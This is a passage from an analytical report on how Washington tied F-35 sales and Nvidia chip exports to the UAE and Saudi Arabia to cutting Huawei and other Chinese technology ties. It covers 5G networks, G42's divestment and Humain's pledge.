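By early 2022, the Emirati government was saying that Huawei's 5G technology would not touch the military sector, according to Emily Harding of CSIS. Harding called this an "optimistic aspiration" because commercial and military systems tend to overlap, though she thought a strict separation was possible but expensive. Andreas Krieg of King's College London was more doubtful, saying that even if the armed forces used separate frequencies, their signals would still pass through masts that 5G operators could reach. C4ISRNET's *F-35 fighters, 5G networks, and how the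 UAE is trying to balance* reported both views. Neither analyst cited a leak, so both were arguing about what could happen.

The same article reported that the UAE had stopped work on a suspected Chinese military site at Abu Dhabi's port. Anwar Gargash, a senior Emirati diplomat, acknowledged this in December 2021 but denied that the site was military. The UAE was evidently willing to make a concession when Washington objected, at least when that meant stopping work at one site. This fits the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argument that trade with China makes Gulf states reluctant to follow Washington outside core security matters. The UAE and the United States may simply disagree about whether a phone network is a core security matter.

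Price probably made Huawei harder to refuse, but the evidence is thin. Harding said Huawei was "by far" the cheapest choice, and Huawei advertises its microwave equipment partly on lifetime cost, but Gulf operators have not published competing bids. Albalooshi praised the microwave links in 2025 for their capacity, flexibility and speed of installation. The quality of the equipment is a plausible reason too. According to the Middle East Institute, Huawei had proposed 11,423 items for the global 5G standards against 4,493 from the American company Qualcomm, though a count of proposals does not measure their quality. Gulf Business reported that 12 of Huawei's first 77 5G contracts were with Middle Eastern operators.

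The Carnegie Endowment's 2020 analysis suggests that Gulf governments had a political reason to choose Huawei, because China's top-down approach to the internet suits them better than the American one. That preference may matter for surveillance or data laws, but it explains little about equipment, since their operators also bought plenty from Swedish and Finnish companies.

### Chinese clouds and government data

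Saudi Arabia's ties with Huawei grew beyond phone networks after the American campaign. TRENDS MENA reported that the two countries announced deals worth $50 billion when Xi Jinping visited in December 2022. News reports at the time listed a memorandum with Huawei on cloud computing and high-tech complexes in Saudi cities. In September 2023 Huawei announced a cloud data centre in Riyadh, shortly after Washington extended its licensing requirements for advanced AI chips to parts of the Middle East. TRENDS MENA also reported that Huawei planned to invest $400 million in Saudi chip technology, though such announcements are weak evidence of later spending.

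The earlier memorandum is evidence against the idea that Riyadh turned to Huawei because Washington had restricted chips, despite the timing. In *Digital Dead Heat in the Desert*, Paul Wang, an editor at the news outlet Alhurra, gives a more ordinary explanation, that Chinese companies build quickly and avoid political entanglements.

A Chinese company that stores a government's records has a more direct route to the data than one that supplies its mobile masts. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* (2025) reported that TAMM, Abu Dhabi's platform for government services, relied on Tencent Cloud, and that Huawei Cloud was helping the Saudi government build a large data platform. The article recommended that Washington require both governments to move to US cloud providers in order to receive chips. Alibaba Cloud, another Chinese company, was still expanding in September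 2026, when it pledged more data centre capacity, according to Zhou (2026) in *Digital Silk Road*.

### How much Huawei equipment remains

No published figure gives Huawei's share of the 5G equipment in either country, and the closest substitutes are regional. The research firm Omdia ranked Huawei first in radio equipment in three of five world regions in 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Omdia on resurgence of Huawei* (2025), and Nokiamob's *Huawei overtakes Nokia outside China as Open RAN stalls* included the Middle East and Africa among the areas Huawei dominated. These rankings mostly describe new sales across dozens of countries. An operator could have stopped buying from Huawei years ago and still run thousands of its antennas, or have started buying recently and run few.

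Defense One (2025) reported that Emirati engineers maintain Huawei-supplied 5G networks near Al Dhafra Air Base, which US forces use. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged as the newest battleground* (June 2026) reported that Huawei equipment still underpinned 5G in the region. Neither source gives the number of masts.

No operator in either country has announced that it removed Huawei equipment from a public network. An operator might prefer to do that quietly, so the lack of an announcement is not proof. But e& was adding Huawei software to its core in late 2025, and du was signing new agreements with Huawei in 2026, which would be odd if they were removing its equipment. G42 reported removing Chinese hardware from its own data centres, not from a public network. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* noted in 2025 that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still present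 in the UAE after that removal had begun.

### Adopted, limited or refused

| Period | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Adopts. Huawei supplies core and radio at Etisalat and helps build du's network; Ericsson and Nokia also supply Etisalat's radio | Adopts, with work split. Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia all supply stc; Huawei and Nokia supply Zain |
| 2020–2022 | Adopts, with a stated limit: no Huawei 5G in the military | Adopts. Zain gives Nokia more work; the government signs a cloud memorandum with Huawei |
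| 2023–2024 | Adopts. du signs a 5G-Advanced memorandum with Huawei | Adopts, and extends to a Huawei cloud data centre in Riyadh |
| 2025–2026 | Adopts more deeply. Huawei software enters e&'s core | Adopts, with work split. stc signs a long agreement with Ericsson; Zain keeps working with Huawei |

Neither country refused Huawei in any year. The UAE's limit on military use is the only one that either government is known to have described as a security measure.

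Judged by the four tests, the American demand to exclude Huawei failed immediately because neither government accepted it. The UAE's narrower promise about the military did better, since the UAE seems to have made it willingly, but outsiders cannot tell whether it was kept. They can roughly check civilian networks using company announcements, but they have nothing comparable for an air base. The Emirati regulator is a poor substitute for an outside inspector because it opened a laboratory with Huawei.

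Washington's record on enforcement is mixed. There is no public sign that it stopped sharing intelligence with the UAE or Saudi Arabia over Huawei, but it did let the F-35 talks with the UAE stall. In July 2026, while Huawei was still in the networks of both Emirati operators, it eased chip licensing for the UAE. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reported that no other Middle Eastern state has the status this gave the UAE.

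This is hard to reconcile with Zhou, who wrote in October of that year that Gulf countries could get the most advanced American chips only if they removed Chinese technology from their "core networks". If that meant the phone networks, Washington had already waived the condition for the UAE. In practice, the condition more likely covers the companies that receive chips and the data centres where they run them, as with G42. That leaves Chinese equipment in the public network that some of the data centres' users will connect through.

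## The F-35 sales, one stalled and one approved

When the UAE agreed to buy the F-35 in January 2021, Etisalat had already chosen Huawei for its masts and core network, and Washington had approved the sale anyway. The argument over Huawei became serious only after the two governments signed, and the UAE left the talks in December 2021. In September 2026 the State Department approved the sale of 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia, whose main operators also use Huawei.

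### How the UAE got its agreement

The UAE first asked for the F-35 in 2010. According to The Soufan Center, the Obama administration set the request aside partly because Israeli leaders said the sale would erode their military edge. Some US officials also feared that it would upset nuclear talks with Iran. Both objections weakened under President Trump, who took a hard line on Iran. By then Israel had its own F-35s, and in 2020 the UAE normalised relations with Israel and linked its request for the jets to that step.

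The State Department's notice to Congress that year, reproduced by DefenceTalk, covered up to 50 F-35s and 54 engines for an estimated $10.4 billion. In December the Senate rejected an attempt to block the sales. The governments finalised letters of agreement, the contracts in a US government arms sale, on 19 January 2021, the day before Joe Biden became president. The deal also included 18 MQ-9B drones at $2.97 billion and munitions at $10 billion, which brought the total to about $23 billion, according to *United Arab Emirates Embassy in Washington, DC Statement on Letters of Agreement* (2021). The letters set costs, technical specifications and expected delivery dates.

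The embassy's statement does not mention Huawei or China. The letters themselves are not public, and they may have included security terms that the statement omits. But if they had no clause on Huawei, the later quarrel was over a new demand, and the UAE could fairly complain that the terms had become stricter after it signed.

Biden put the deal on hold soon after taking office, partly because of criticism of the UAE's role in the war in Yemen, AP (2021) reported. In April 2021 the State Department confirmed that the sales would go ahead, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE and the F-35*. Talks continued afterward because US officials wanted an understanding of what the UAE would do before, during and after delivery.

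### Huawei and the port

US officials repeatedly pushed the UAE to drop Huawei from its telecom network, saying the equipment could put US weapons at risk, according to Salem, Hansler and Alkhaldi in the CNN report *UAE suspends multi-billion dollar weapons deal in sign of growing frustration*. In their account, the demand covered the national network, not only the air bases. Press reports in 2021, citing unnamed officials, put the deadline at about four years, so that Huawei would be gone before the first jets arrived. Emirati officials reportedly asked for more time and an affordable replacement. If those reports are right, the UAE had not ruled out removing Huawei at that point and was negotiating the terms.

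Mira Resnick, a deputy assistant secretary of state, came closest to publicly confirming the link. When CNN asked her whether the UAE would have to choose between Huawei and the F-35, she said that the United States had to protect the jet's technology and that the two governments were discussing "the choices they can make now" to stay in the programme. She did not say yes directly, but her answer makes little sense unless Huawei was an issue.

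The other demand concerned the suspected Chinese military site at Khalifa Port, near Abu Dhabi, where a Chinese shipping group operates. Daniel Mouton, a former National Security Council official, later told Gosselin-Malo (2024), in *Emirati F-35 prospects languish amid high-stakes Chinese, US courting*, that China could use a base there to watch US activity in the Gulf. He said the base and China's growing technical infrastructure together could have endangered the F-35 for every country that flies it.

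The UAE gave way here and stopped the work. Gargash, the Emirati diplomat who denied that the site was military, said it would be "foolish" not to address the concerns of a major ally. So the UAE made a concession it thought unnecessary, and defended it in public, within days of suspending the F-35 talks. This concession may have been much cheaper than replacing Huawei.

The concession may not have lasted. Gosselin-Malo cites a *Washington Post* report that US officials detected new activity at the site in 2023. The activity could be innocent, since the site is a working commercial port, and public accounts do not establish what it was.

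### Why the UAE suspended the talks

On 14 December 2021 the UAE told the United States that it would suspend discussions. An Emirati official gave CNN three reasons: "Technical requirements, sovereign operational restrictions, and cost/benefit analysis". Huawei is not on that list, though "technical requirements" may have been an indirect reference to it. The official called the United States the UAE's preferred supplier and said the talks might reopen.

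Analysts have offered several explanations since, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The explanation based on Huawei and China has a named American source, since Resnick's remarks are on the record. Its only Emirati sources are the unnamed officials in The Soufan Center's account. Gargash said on the record that he feared a new Cold War between the United States and China, which a small state would suffer from and could do little to influence, but he was speaking about the rivalry in general and not about the jet.

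Unnamed Emirati officials also told AP that the Americans insisted on restricting how and where the UAE could fly the jets, which they said violated its sovereignty. John Kirby, the Pentagon press secretary, confirmed that such requirements existed but called them "universal, nonnegotiable and not specific to the UAE". If he was right, the Emiratis should have expected the requirements when they signed in January, so the requirements don't easily explain why they left in December. The Emiratis may have hoped for an exemption, or US officials may have tightened the terms in between.

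The only source for cost as an objection is the unnamed official's phrase about cost and benefit. The letters had already set the price of the jets, so if the objection was real, the cost probably included something outside the contract, such as replacing Huawei.

Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said the administration had reviewed the sale thoroughly to protect Israel's military edge, but he said in the same remarks that Washington was ready to proceed. Israel had also said in 2020 that it would not oppose the sale of "specific" US weapons to the UAE, which many people took to mean the F-35. Concern for Israel's edge probably explains some of the delay in early 2021 better than it explains the break.

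In *Three Broken Teacups*, Lt Col Christopher Michele of the US Air Force and Joshua Goodman of the Air War College attribute the suspension mainly to Emirati doubts about American protection. They argue that the withdrawal from Afghanistan, the return to talks with Iran and the reluctance to transfer advanced weapons persuaded Emirati leaders that Washington was abandoning them. Some of their best evidence comes too late to explain the suspension. When Iran-backed groups attacked Abu Dhabi in January 2022, the US fighter squadron sent to help took almost four weeks to arrive. They also say the United States has never accused the UAE of mishandling American technology, which would mean it objected to what China might do through Emirati networks, not to anything the UAE had done with earlier weapons.

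The suspension may also have been a bluff. A person familiar with the matter told AP that US officials saw it as a negotiating tactic and that a relatively low-level Emirati official had written the letter. If it was a bluff, it failed, because the talks did not resume.

These explanations are compatible, and the simple model of a buyer's choice shows why. Suppose the F-35 is worth 60 to the UAE and its next best option is worth 35 (the numbers are invented). If removing Huawei lowers the deal's value by 15, the deal is still worth 45 and the UAE accepts. If there is no demand about Huawei but the limits on use lower the value by 15, it also accepts. With both conditions, the deal is worth 30 and the UAE refuses. In that case, an Emirati official who blames the flight restrictions and an American who blames Huawei are both right, and neither condition is the sole cause.

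The limits on use, such as rules about where a pilot may fly, resemble AI safety conditions more closely than the Huawei demand does, because they govern what the buyer does with the technology. If the Emirati complaint was sincere, governments may resent such conditions at least as much as a demand to drop a Chinese supplier. The analogy is loose, since telling a government when it may use its air force is more intrusive than asking a company to test a model before release.

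### Rafales instead

The UAE and France had discussed the order for 80 Rafales for more than ten years before finalising it that same month. The purchase was therefore not an impulsive response to the stalled F-35 sale, even if the timing gave the UAE some leverage.

The Rafale is an imperfect substitute for the F-35 because it is not a stealth aircraft. Michele and Goodman add that the UAE generally prefers American equipment because it comes with training, spare parts and support that other sellers do not always include. The UAE refused anyway, which suggests that it found the US terms too burdensome, had little confidence in the benefits, or both. The refusal only loosely fits the prediction that conditions fail when a buyer has a good alternative, since the Rafale was decent but not equal to the F-35.

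The UAE maintained defence ties with both China and the United States afterwards. It ordered L-15 training jets from China and received the first in 2023. In April 2024 its chief of joint operations discussed cooperation with the head of the Chinese air force in Beijing, and within days Emirati and American defence officials held their annual dialogue in Washington. The Pentagon's summary of that meeting covered missile defence but not the F-35. Mouton still thought the sale "viable", while other experts thought it would not go ahead.

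In September 2024 the Biden administration recognised the UAE as a Major Defense Partner, a status that only India had held, but this did not lead to an F-35 sale. In late 2025 *Trump Says US Will Sell F-35s to Saudi Arabia*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, still described the UAE's ties to China as an obstacle that had prevented a sale, and there is no public sign that talks have resumed. The UAE has instead gone further with France. *UAE and France deepen defence ties with Rafale F5 fighter-jet deal* (Rahman and Rose, 2026) reported on 20 October 2026 that the two countries had reached an agreement on a newer version of the Rafale. The more the UAE invests in French jets, the less it would give up for a future American offer.

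### Saudi Arabia gets a promise and then an approval

Saudi Arabia had wanted the F-35 for years. The Biden administration considered providing it as part of a broad deal in which Saudi Arabia would recognise Israel, but that effort stalled. The Saudis appealed directly to Trump in early 2025. Breaking Defense's *US will sell F-35 to Saudi Arabia* reported that on 17 November he told reporters in the Oval Office that "we'll be selling F-35s". Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House the next day, and the two governments signed a Strategic Defense Agreement.

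Israel did not oppose the sale but asked Trump to make it conditional on normal relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia, according to Axios' *U.S. will sell Saudi Arabia advanced F-35 fighter jets, Trump says* (2025). Washington approved the sale without normal relations in place, although everyone could have checked whether that condition was met.

Krishnamoorthi, Courtney and Norcross raised the China question at once, in a 19 November letter to the two departments published by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025). Besides the questions about Huawei's and China Telecom's services, they asked whether Saudi Arabia might trade F-35 technology for Chinese ballistic missiles. Their last question was whether the administration had asked Riyadh to end its military and digital cooperation with China as a term of the sale, which suggests nobody had told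 them of any such term. They wanted answers by 3 December.

Ten months later it was still unclear. The *New York Times* reported on 16 September 2026 that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had examined Chinese military access to Saudi bases and questioned whether the two governments could secure the sites that would hold the jets. According to Ynet's summary, intelligence officials had asked whether Saudi Arabia would remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from communications infrastructure and defence installations tied to the F-35. The Jerusalem Post's *US officials warn China could acquire F-35 tech through Saudi Arabia* adds that the DIA assessment recommended letting only American and Saudi personnel into the storage sites. All of this comes from officials describing an internal assessment, and the State Department and Pentagon declined to comment.

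If Riyadh had already agreed to remove the equipment, the Pentagon's analysts would presumably not have been wondering whether it would do so, though they may not have known everything the negotiators did. The removal they had in mind seems narrower than what Washington wanted from the UAE, since it covers infrastructure connected to the jets and not a whole country's phone network. A narrow demand would be cheaper for Saudi Arabia to meet, but it would leave in place most of the equipment that stc and Zain use.

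The State Department notified Congress the next day. The package of 48 aircraft, 49 engines, communications equipment, spare parts and support would cost an estimated $24.3 billion, according to Reuters' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026). The department argued that the jets would help Saudi Arabia deter threats and "will not alter the military balance in the region", in passages quoted by i24NEWS's *US moves ahead with $24.3 billion F-35 sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026). Neither outlet mentioned a condition on Chinese equipment, though such a condition would have been news the day after the DIA story.

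The lack of a Huawei condition in the notice is weak evidence that none exists, because governments usually keep the detailed security terms of an arms sale out of public documents. The UAE's experience also shows that a dispute over Huawei can begin after the notice, the Senate vote and even the signing of the deal.

### What Congress did

The House was in recess until November, so the 30-day review period ended before its members returned. Krishnamoorthi said the sale could put "the crown jewels of American military technology" within Beijing's reach, but the resolutions senators introduced during those weeks were about other deals. On 17 September, Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders moved against a $5 billion sale of bombs to Saudi Arabia (Zhang, *Markey Moves to Block $5B US Bombs Sale to Saudi Arabia*, 2026). In October, Markey and Merkley introduced a resolution against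 a US-Saudi nuclear agreement (Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). There is no public sign of a vote on the jets.

The senators may have judged that Yemen and nuclear weapons would win more votes than telecom equipment. They would also have had to override a veto. Congress did not apply the pressure on Huawei that the administration had left out.

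On 28 September Krishnamoorthi raised a different concern about the F-35's security, demanding answers from the defence secretary about parts that someone had diverted to Hong Kong on their way from Australia to the United States, and that the Chinese government had reportedly obtained (Representative Krishnamoorthi's *Krishnamoorthi Demands Answers from Hegseth After China Reportedly Obtains F-35 Parts* (2026)). The incident involved no Gulf network. China would not learn everything from spare parts that it might from a compromised base, but keeping the jet out of the Gulf would not by itself keep its technology from China.

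### Why the outcomes differ

| | UAE, 2020–2021 | Saudi Arabia, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jets | Up to 50 for $10.4 billion | 48 for $24.3 billion |
| Huawei in public 5G networks | Yes | Yes |
| Other Chinese military concern | Suspected site at Khalifa Port | Ballistic missiles, help with missile production, access to bases |
| Relations with Israel | Normalised in 2020 | Not normalised |
| Attacks on its territory at the time | None until January 2022 | From Iran, with renewed fighting against the Houthis |
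| President who approved the sale | Trump | Trump |
| President during the later talks | Biden | Trump |
| Stage reached | Signed, then suspended | Approved by the State Department |

Concerns about China and Israel held up the sale to the UAE, and the Saudi case looks at least as difficult on both. Saudi Arabia buys Chinese ballistic missiles and does not recognise Israel. So something else must have counted in its favour, and there are several possible explanations.

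The obvious explanation for the different outcomes is the president. Trump approved both sales while Huawei was in the buyers' networks, and the pressure on the UAE came mostly under Biden. But Trump also expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme over its Russian air defences, so he does not always overlook a buyer's ties with a rival. And the UAE still has no F-35s almost two years into his second term, though it may have stopped asking for them.

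War may also help explain why the Saudi sale was approved. Iran has been attacking Saudi Arabia, and the kingdom's armed forces have struggled to defend it. Morganbesser (2026) notes in *Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale* that the Saudi defence minister went to Washington in July to lobby for the jets. That same month, the State Department justified another arms sale by calling the kingdom a Major non-NATO Ally, according to L'Orient Today's *US approves nearly $2 billion in arms sales to Saudi Arabia* (2026). A government that needs its partner's bases and cooperation in a war is less likely to want a dispute over Huawei equipment. But a leak of the jet's radar or stealth data would do the most harm during a war, so a more cautious administration could have seen the war as a reason to insist on conditions.

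Saudi Arabia is also the largest customer for US arms and agreed to a package worth nearly $142 billion in 2025. The Saudi F-35 sale is worth more than twice as much as the UAE's for slightly fewer jets, although the packages include different equipment and support. This is consistent with the third prediction from bargaining theory, that conditions weaken when the supplier badly wants the deal.

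The UAE had another jet on order and decided it could wait for the F-35. Saudi Arabia already flies European Typhoons, but its attempt to buy more had run into German objections over human rights, according to The Aviationist's *Trump Says F-35 Sale to Saudi Arabia Has Been Approved* (2026). Because its alternative was weaker, Riyadh might have conceded more than Abu Dhabi if Washington had pressed it, but there is no public evidence that Washington did.

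All of these changed together between 2021 and 2026, and with only two sales, any one of them could account for the difference. I think a bigger problem is that the comparison is between a finished bargain and an unfinished one. In January 2021 the UAE had an approved notice, a favourable Senate vote and signed letters, which is further than Saudi Arabia is known to have got, and anyone judging the UAE sale then would have called it a success. Deliveries to Saudi Arabia will probably stretch beyond Trump's term, and a later president could raise Huawei again, as Biden did. If that happened and Riyadh then balked, who was president would look like much the best explanation for the difference. If Trump's own Pentagon held up deliveries until the Chinese equipment was gone, that explanation would look weak.

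### The four tests

The UAE did not accept the condition on Huawei, at least not on terms that Washington would agree to, so the other tests never applied to that condition. It did accept the condition on Khalifa Port and stopped work there, but activity reported in 2023 makes it doubtful that it kept to the condition. Outsiders could evidently check, since new construction is visible from outside the site, unlike a change to network software.

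Enforcement is harder to judge because the UAE ended the F-35 talks itself, so Washington did not have to decide. Blinken said at the time that the United States was still ready to go ahead with the sale. After the reports of new activity at the port, the United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner and later eased its access to AI chips, and it imposed no public penalty.

The tests are hard to apply to Saudi Arabia because Washington has announced no condition about Huawei and Riyadh has announced no promise. If either exists privately, the DIA's proposal to restrict the storage sites would let Americans check who enters them, but not check the phone masts outside. Officials approved the sale even though they had had the intelligence warning in some form since November 2025. The approval came one day after the press reported that warning.

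## How G42 and Humain behaved when chips depended on cutting Chinese ties

Huawei stayed in both countries' phone networks despite the arguments over the F-35. Bargaining over AI chips has brought more change, but only within particular companies. While they were asking Washington for chips, G42 said it had removed its Chinese hardware, and Humain's chief executive promised never to buy from Huawei.

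### G42's ties to China and its understanding with Washington

G42, founded in 2018, did business with both the United States and China in its first years. In 2020 it became the first Emirati company to announce an international office in Israel, and it later signed agreements with Microsoft and OpenAI. Fortune (2023), summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reported that Huawei had provided G42's technology infrastructure. G42 also had links to BGI Genomics, a Chinese biotechnology company, and to ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok.

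In 2022 G42 and a fund owned by the state holding company ADQ launched 42XFund, a $10 billion technology fund. Sheikh Tahnoun chaired both G42 and ADQ, according to PE Insights. EnterpriseAM reported that 42XFund was headquartered in Shanghai, where a former head of strategic investments at the Chinese retailer JD.com ran the office.

US officials feared that G42 could pass American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, raised the matter with Sheikh Tahnoun when the sheikh visited him, according to The Decoder's account of the same investigation. In 2023 G42 reached an understanding with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security that it would reduce its presence in China or face possible punitive measures, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact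 to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). Neither side has published the terms, so it is hard to say whether G42 has kept to them.

The threat was probably serious. Companies on the Commerce Department's blacklist, the Entity List, need special permission to receive American technology. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security For Sale*, a partisan staff report from 2026, says G42 had been under evaluation for the list because of its relationships with Huawei and BGI.

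In December 2023 G42 announced that it would stop using Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* (quoted in Fortune, 2023). A few weeks later Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Department that G42 still had "active relationships with blacklisted entities". G42 answered that its partnerships with some Chinese companies were "standard practice among global technology companies", SpaceWar reported. The reply suggests that G42 was giving up these partners because of US pressure and saw nothing wrong with them. It does not contradict the December announcement, since a phase-out takes time.

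### The hardware and Microsoft's investment

Microsoft announced its $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, after what it called "close consultation" with the US and Emirati governments. The Biden administration had stopped Microsoft from investing until G42 made several concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei's equipment from its networks, according to *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington research institute.

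Two months after the deal was announced, Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, said at a public event that it was a "positive development" because it offered Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*). G42 therefore replaced Huawei with a better supplier, and also gained money and help in getting export licences.

The hardware removal is the best evidence that G42 was sincere about cutting Chinese ties. G42's figure for the scrapped equipment is $1.7 billion to $2 billion, more than Microsoft invested. If that is the original purchase price, G42 lost less, because servers lose value quickly, but the removal was still expensive and hard to reverse.

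The Microsoft staff who watched some of the removal are imperfect witnesses, because Microsoft owns part of G42 and would lose by reporting that its partner had cheated. But it also had reason to report any cheating, since it would have been embarrassed in Washington if someone else had found Huawei servers running beside its own. Fortune (2025) reported that some Pentagon officials still doubted G42 would separate entirely from China, despite the UAE's repeated assurances.

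### Where the Chinese investments went

G42 broke with Chinese hardware much more cleanly than with Chinese investments. In February 2024, 42XFund told the *Financial Times* that it had completely withdrawn from investments in China, according to DailyAI's *Abu Dhabi-based AI firm G42 cuts ties with Chinese firms* (2024). The holdings it reportedly sold included a stake of about $100 million in ByteDance.

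Five months later, Bloomberg (2024) reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over the fund's management. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that the fund had stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com and that Lunate would hire a small team to help manage them. This is hard to reconcile with a complete withdrawal. The fund may have sold its direct shares in ByteDance and kept stakes in subsidiaries, or one of the two reports may be wrong. 42XFund did not respond to Bloomberg, and Lunate declined to comment.

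Sheikh Tahnoun oversees both managers. In July 2024, Lunate was a unit of International Holding Company (IHC), a listed conglomerate he chairs. His private investment firm, Royal Group, owned most of IHC and was also G42's parent. Lunate, which manages about $115 billion, now belongs to Chimera Investment, another company he controls, according to The Circuit's *ADQ chief Mohamed Alsuwaidi steps down to steer Lunate*. The boundaries between these companies can be loose. For example, IHC reported in a filing that it had acquired a controlling stake in G42, but a spokesperson then said the deal had not gone through.

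This could reasonably be called compliance. The understanding was with G42, and G42 no longer manages the fund. Lunate is a financial investor, and buying shares in ByteDance does not give ByteDance access to chips in Abu Dhabi. Selling shares in private Chinese companies quickly would also have meant accepting a poor price, and Washington may not have demanded that.

The case against is that Washington worried about G42 largely because of its chairman, and he still has an interest in the success of those Chinese companies. His staff also still have reasons to deal with them. If a buyer can satisfy a divestment condition by moving assets from one of its owner's companies to another, the owner gives up almost nothing. Bloomberg's sources questioned whether the arrangement fitted US strategic goals, and the Senate Democrats' report says that G42 was trying to obscure its ties to Beijing.

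The right reading depends on the purpose of the divestment. If Commerce mainly wanted to keep chips and data away from China, the servers and customers matter much more than the shares, and the transfer does little harm. If it also wanted Sheikh Tahnoun to choose a side, the transfer largely defeated that purpose. The Biden White House seems to have wanted him to choose. It sent top officials to tell him that his country had to choose between the United States and China for its AI industry, according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025).

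### The intelligence reports about Huawei and missiles

On 25 October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that US intelligence agencies had received information in 2022 that G42 had given technology to Huawei, and that China had used it to extend the range of two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. These missiles would give Chinese pilots more time to target American fighters in a war over Taiwan.

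The newspaper cited six people, according to India.com's *India's close Muslim friend provided China with military technology used by Pakistan* (2025). Two of them said the technology went from G42 to Huawei, and two said it included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. It was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law. G42 rejected the claims as "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent".

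The intelligence is still secret, and FDD, which is critical of the UAE's China policy, called the transfer "unconfirmed". The Senate Democrats say that G42 provided *American* technology, but Middle East Eye and The Week do not state where the software came from.

Even if the report is accurate, the transfer did not breach the 2023 understanding, because it happened earlier. US officials knew of the intelligence when they negotiated. They debated whether to cooperate more closely with the UAE on condition that it stopped working with China, and chose to try. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, reportedly told senior Emirati officials "one strike and you're out".

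Washington learned of the alleged transfer from its spies, years before G42 agreed to inspections of its data centres. An inspector counting chips in a server hall would not have noticed someone sending flight software to a business partner. This fits the prediction that conditions fail where breaches are hard to see, but only weakly supports it, because the case is disputed and predates the condition.

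### Why the chips took so long to arrive

The US Commerce Department extended its licensing rules for advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia in October 2023. Licences came slowly over the following year. G42 received some under President Biden after adopting security measures that it described as "built specifically to meet and exceed license conditions", according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.

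In May 2025, during President Trump's visit, the US and UAE governments envisaged the UAE buying up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Data centres and projects run by US firms would get 400,000, and G42 would get 100,000. In Saudi Arabia, Humain spoke of 600,000 chips over three years. Very few of the chips for either country arrived that year.

Press explanations for the delay changed over the following months. In July the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some US officials were holding up the Emirati deal because they feared the chips would end up in Chinese hands, and that the deal might stay on hold until the UAE accepted revised terms, according to investingLive. In October the newspaper reported a second reason, that the UAE had not yet made the investments it had promised in the United States and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted those settled first.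 The delay frustrated Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, investingLive (2025) reported. Tom's Hardware noted conflicting accounts, including an Nvidia executive's denial that the company had any concerns about the deal.

A supplier that withholds chips because of China is enforcing a security condition, but one that withholds them until it receives investment may stop caring about security once the money arrives. The Emirati government could also have drawn the wrong lesson from the delay if it did not know which reason mattered more. G42 had little more to offer on security, as Semafor noted that G42's protocols already met industry standards. Sheikh Tahnoun and G42 executives travelled repeatedly to Washington in 2025 to make their case.

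In early October 2025 Commerce reportedly granted Nvidia its first licences under the deal, for US customers in the UAE, according to AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*. G42 received none in that round, and some officials wanted to cut off its direct access to chips. Supplying only American operators would have been cautious, because they answer to American courts.

Commerce changed course within weeks, approving chip sales to G42 and Humain on 19 November (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Each company could buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent. The *Financial Times* had published its missile story 25 days before the approval, and FDD had responded by urging the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE.

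Each allocation would fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts. G42's was roughly a third of the number of chips it had sought per year. Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department added that it "is engaging with the companies" about those requirements, which suggests officials were still working out some details when they announced the approvals.

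Deliveries remained slow after that. Humain had received at least some of its chips by December. G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size by July 2026, when Commerce lifted licensing requirements for the UAE government and approved entities, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

Sheikh Tahnoun's private dealings with the president's family make it harder to tell why the approvals were granted. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to the sheikh agreed to pay half a billion dollars for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Peng Xiao later joined World Liberty's board. The Senate Democrats call this a possible "pay to play" scheme. But G42 waited ten months after the investment for its licence, which covered far fewer chips than it wanted, so the money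 evidently did not buy quick approval. It could still have influenced the later decisions, but there is not enough public evidence to tell.

### Humain's pledge and its Chinese model

Saudi Arabia's clearest commitment came from Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, in an interview at an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2025. He said that Humain had given US officials detailed guarantees, including one not to buy Huawei equipment. "In our case, I will never do that," he said in Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). The US Commerce Department approved chip exports to Humain three weeks later.

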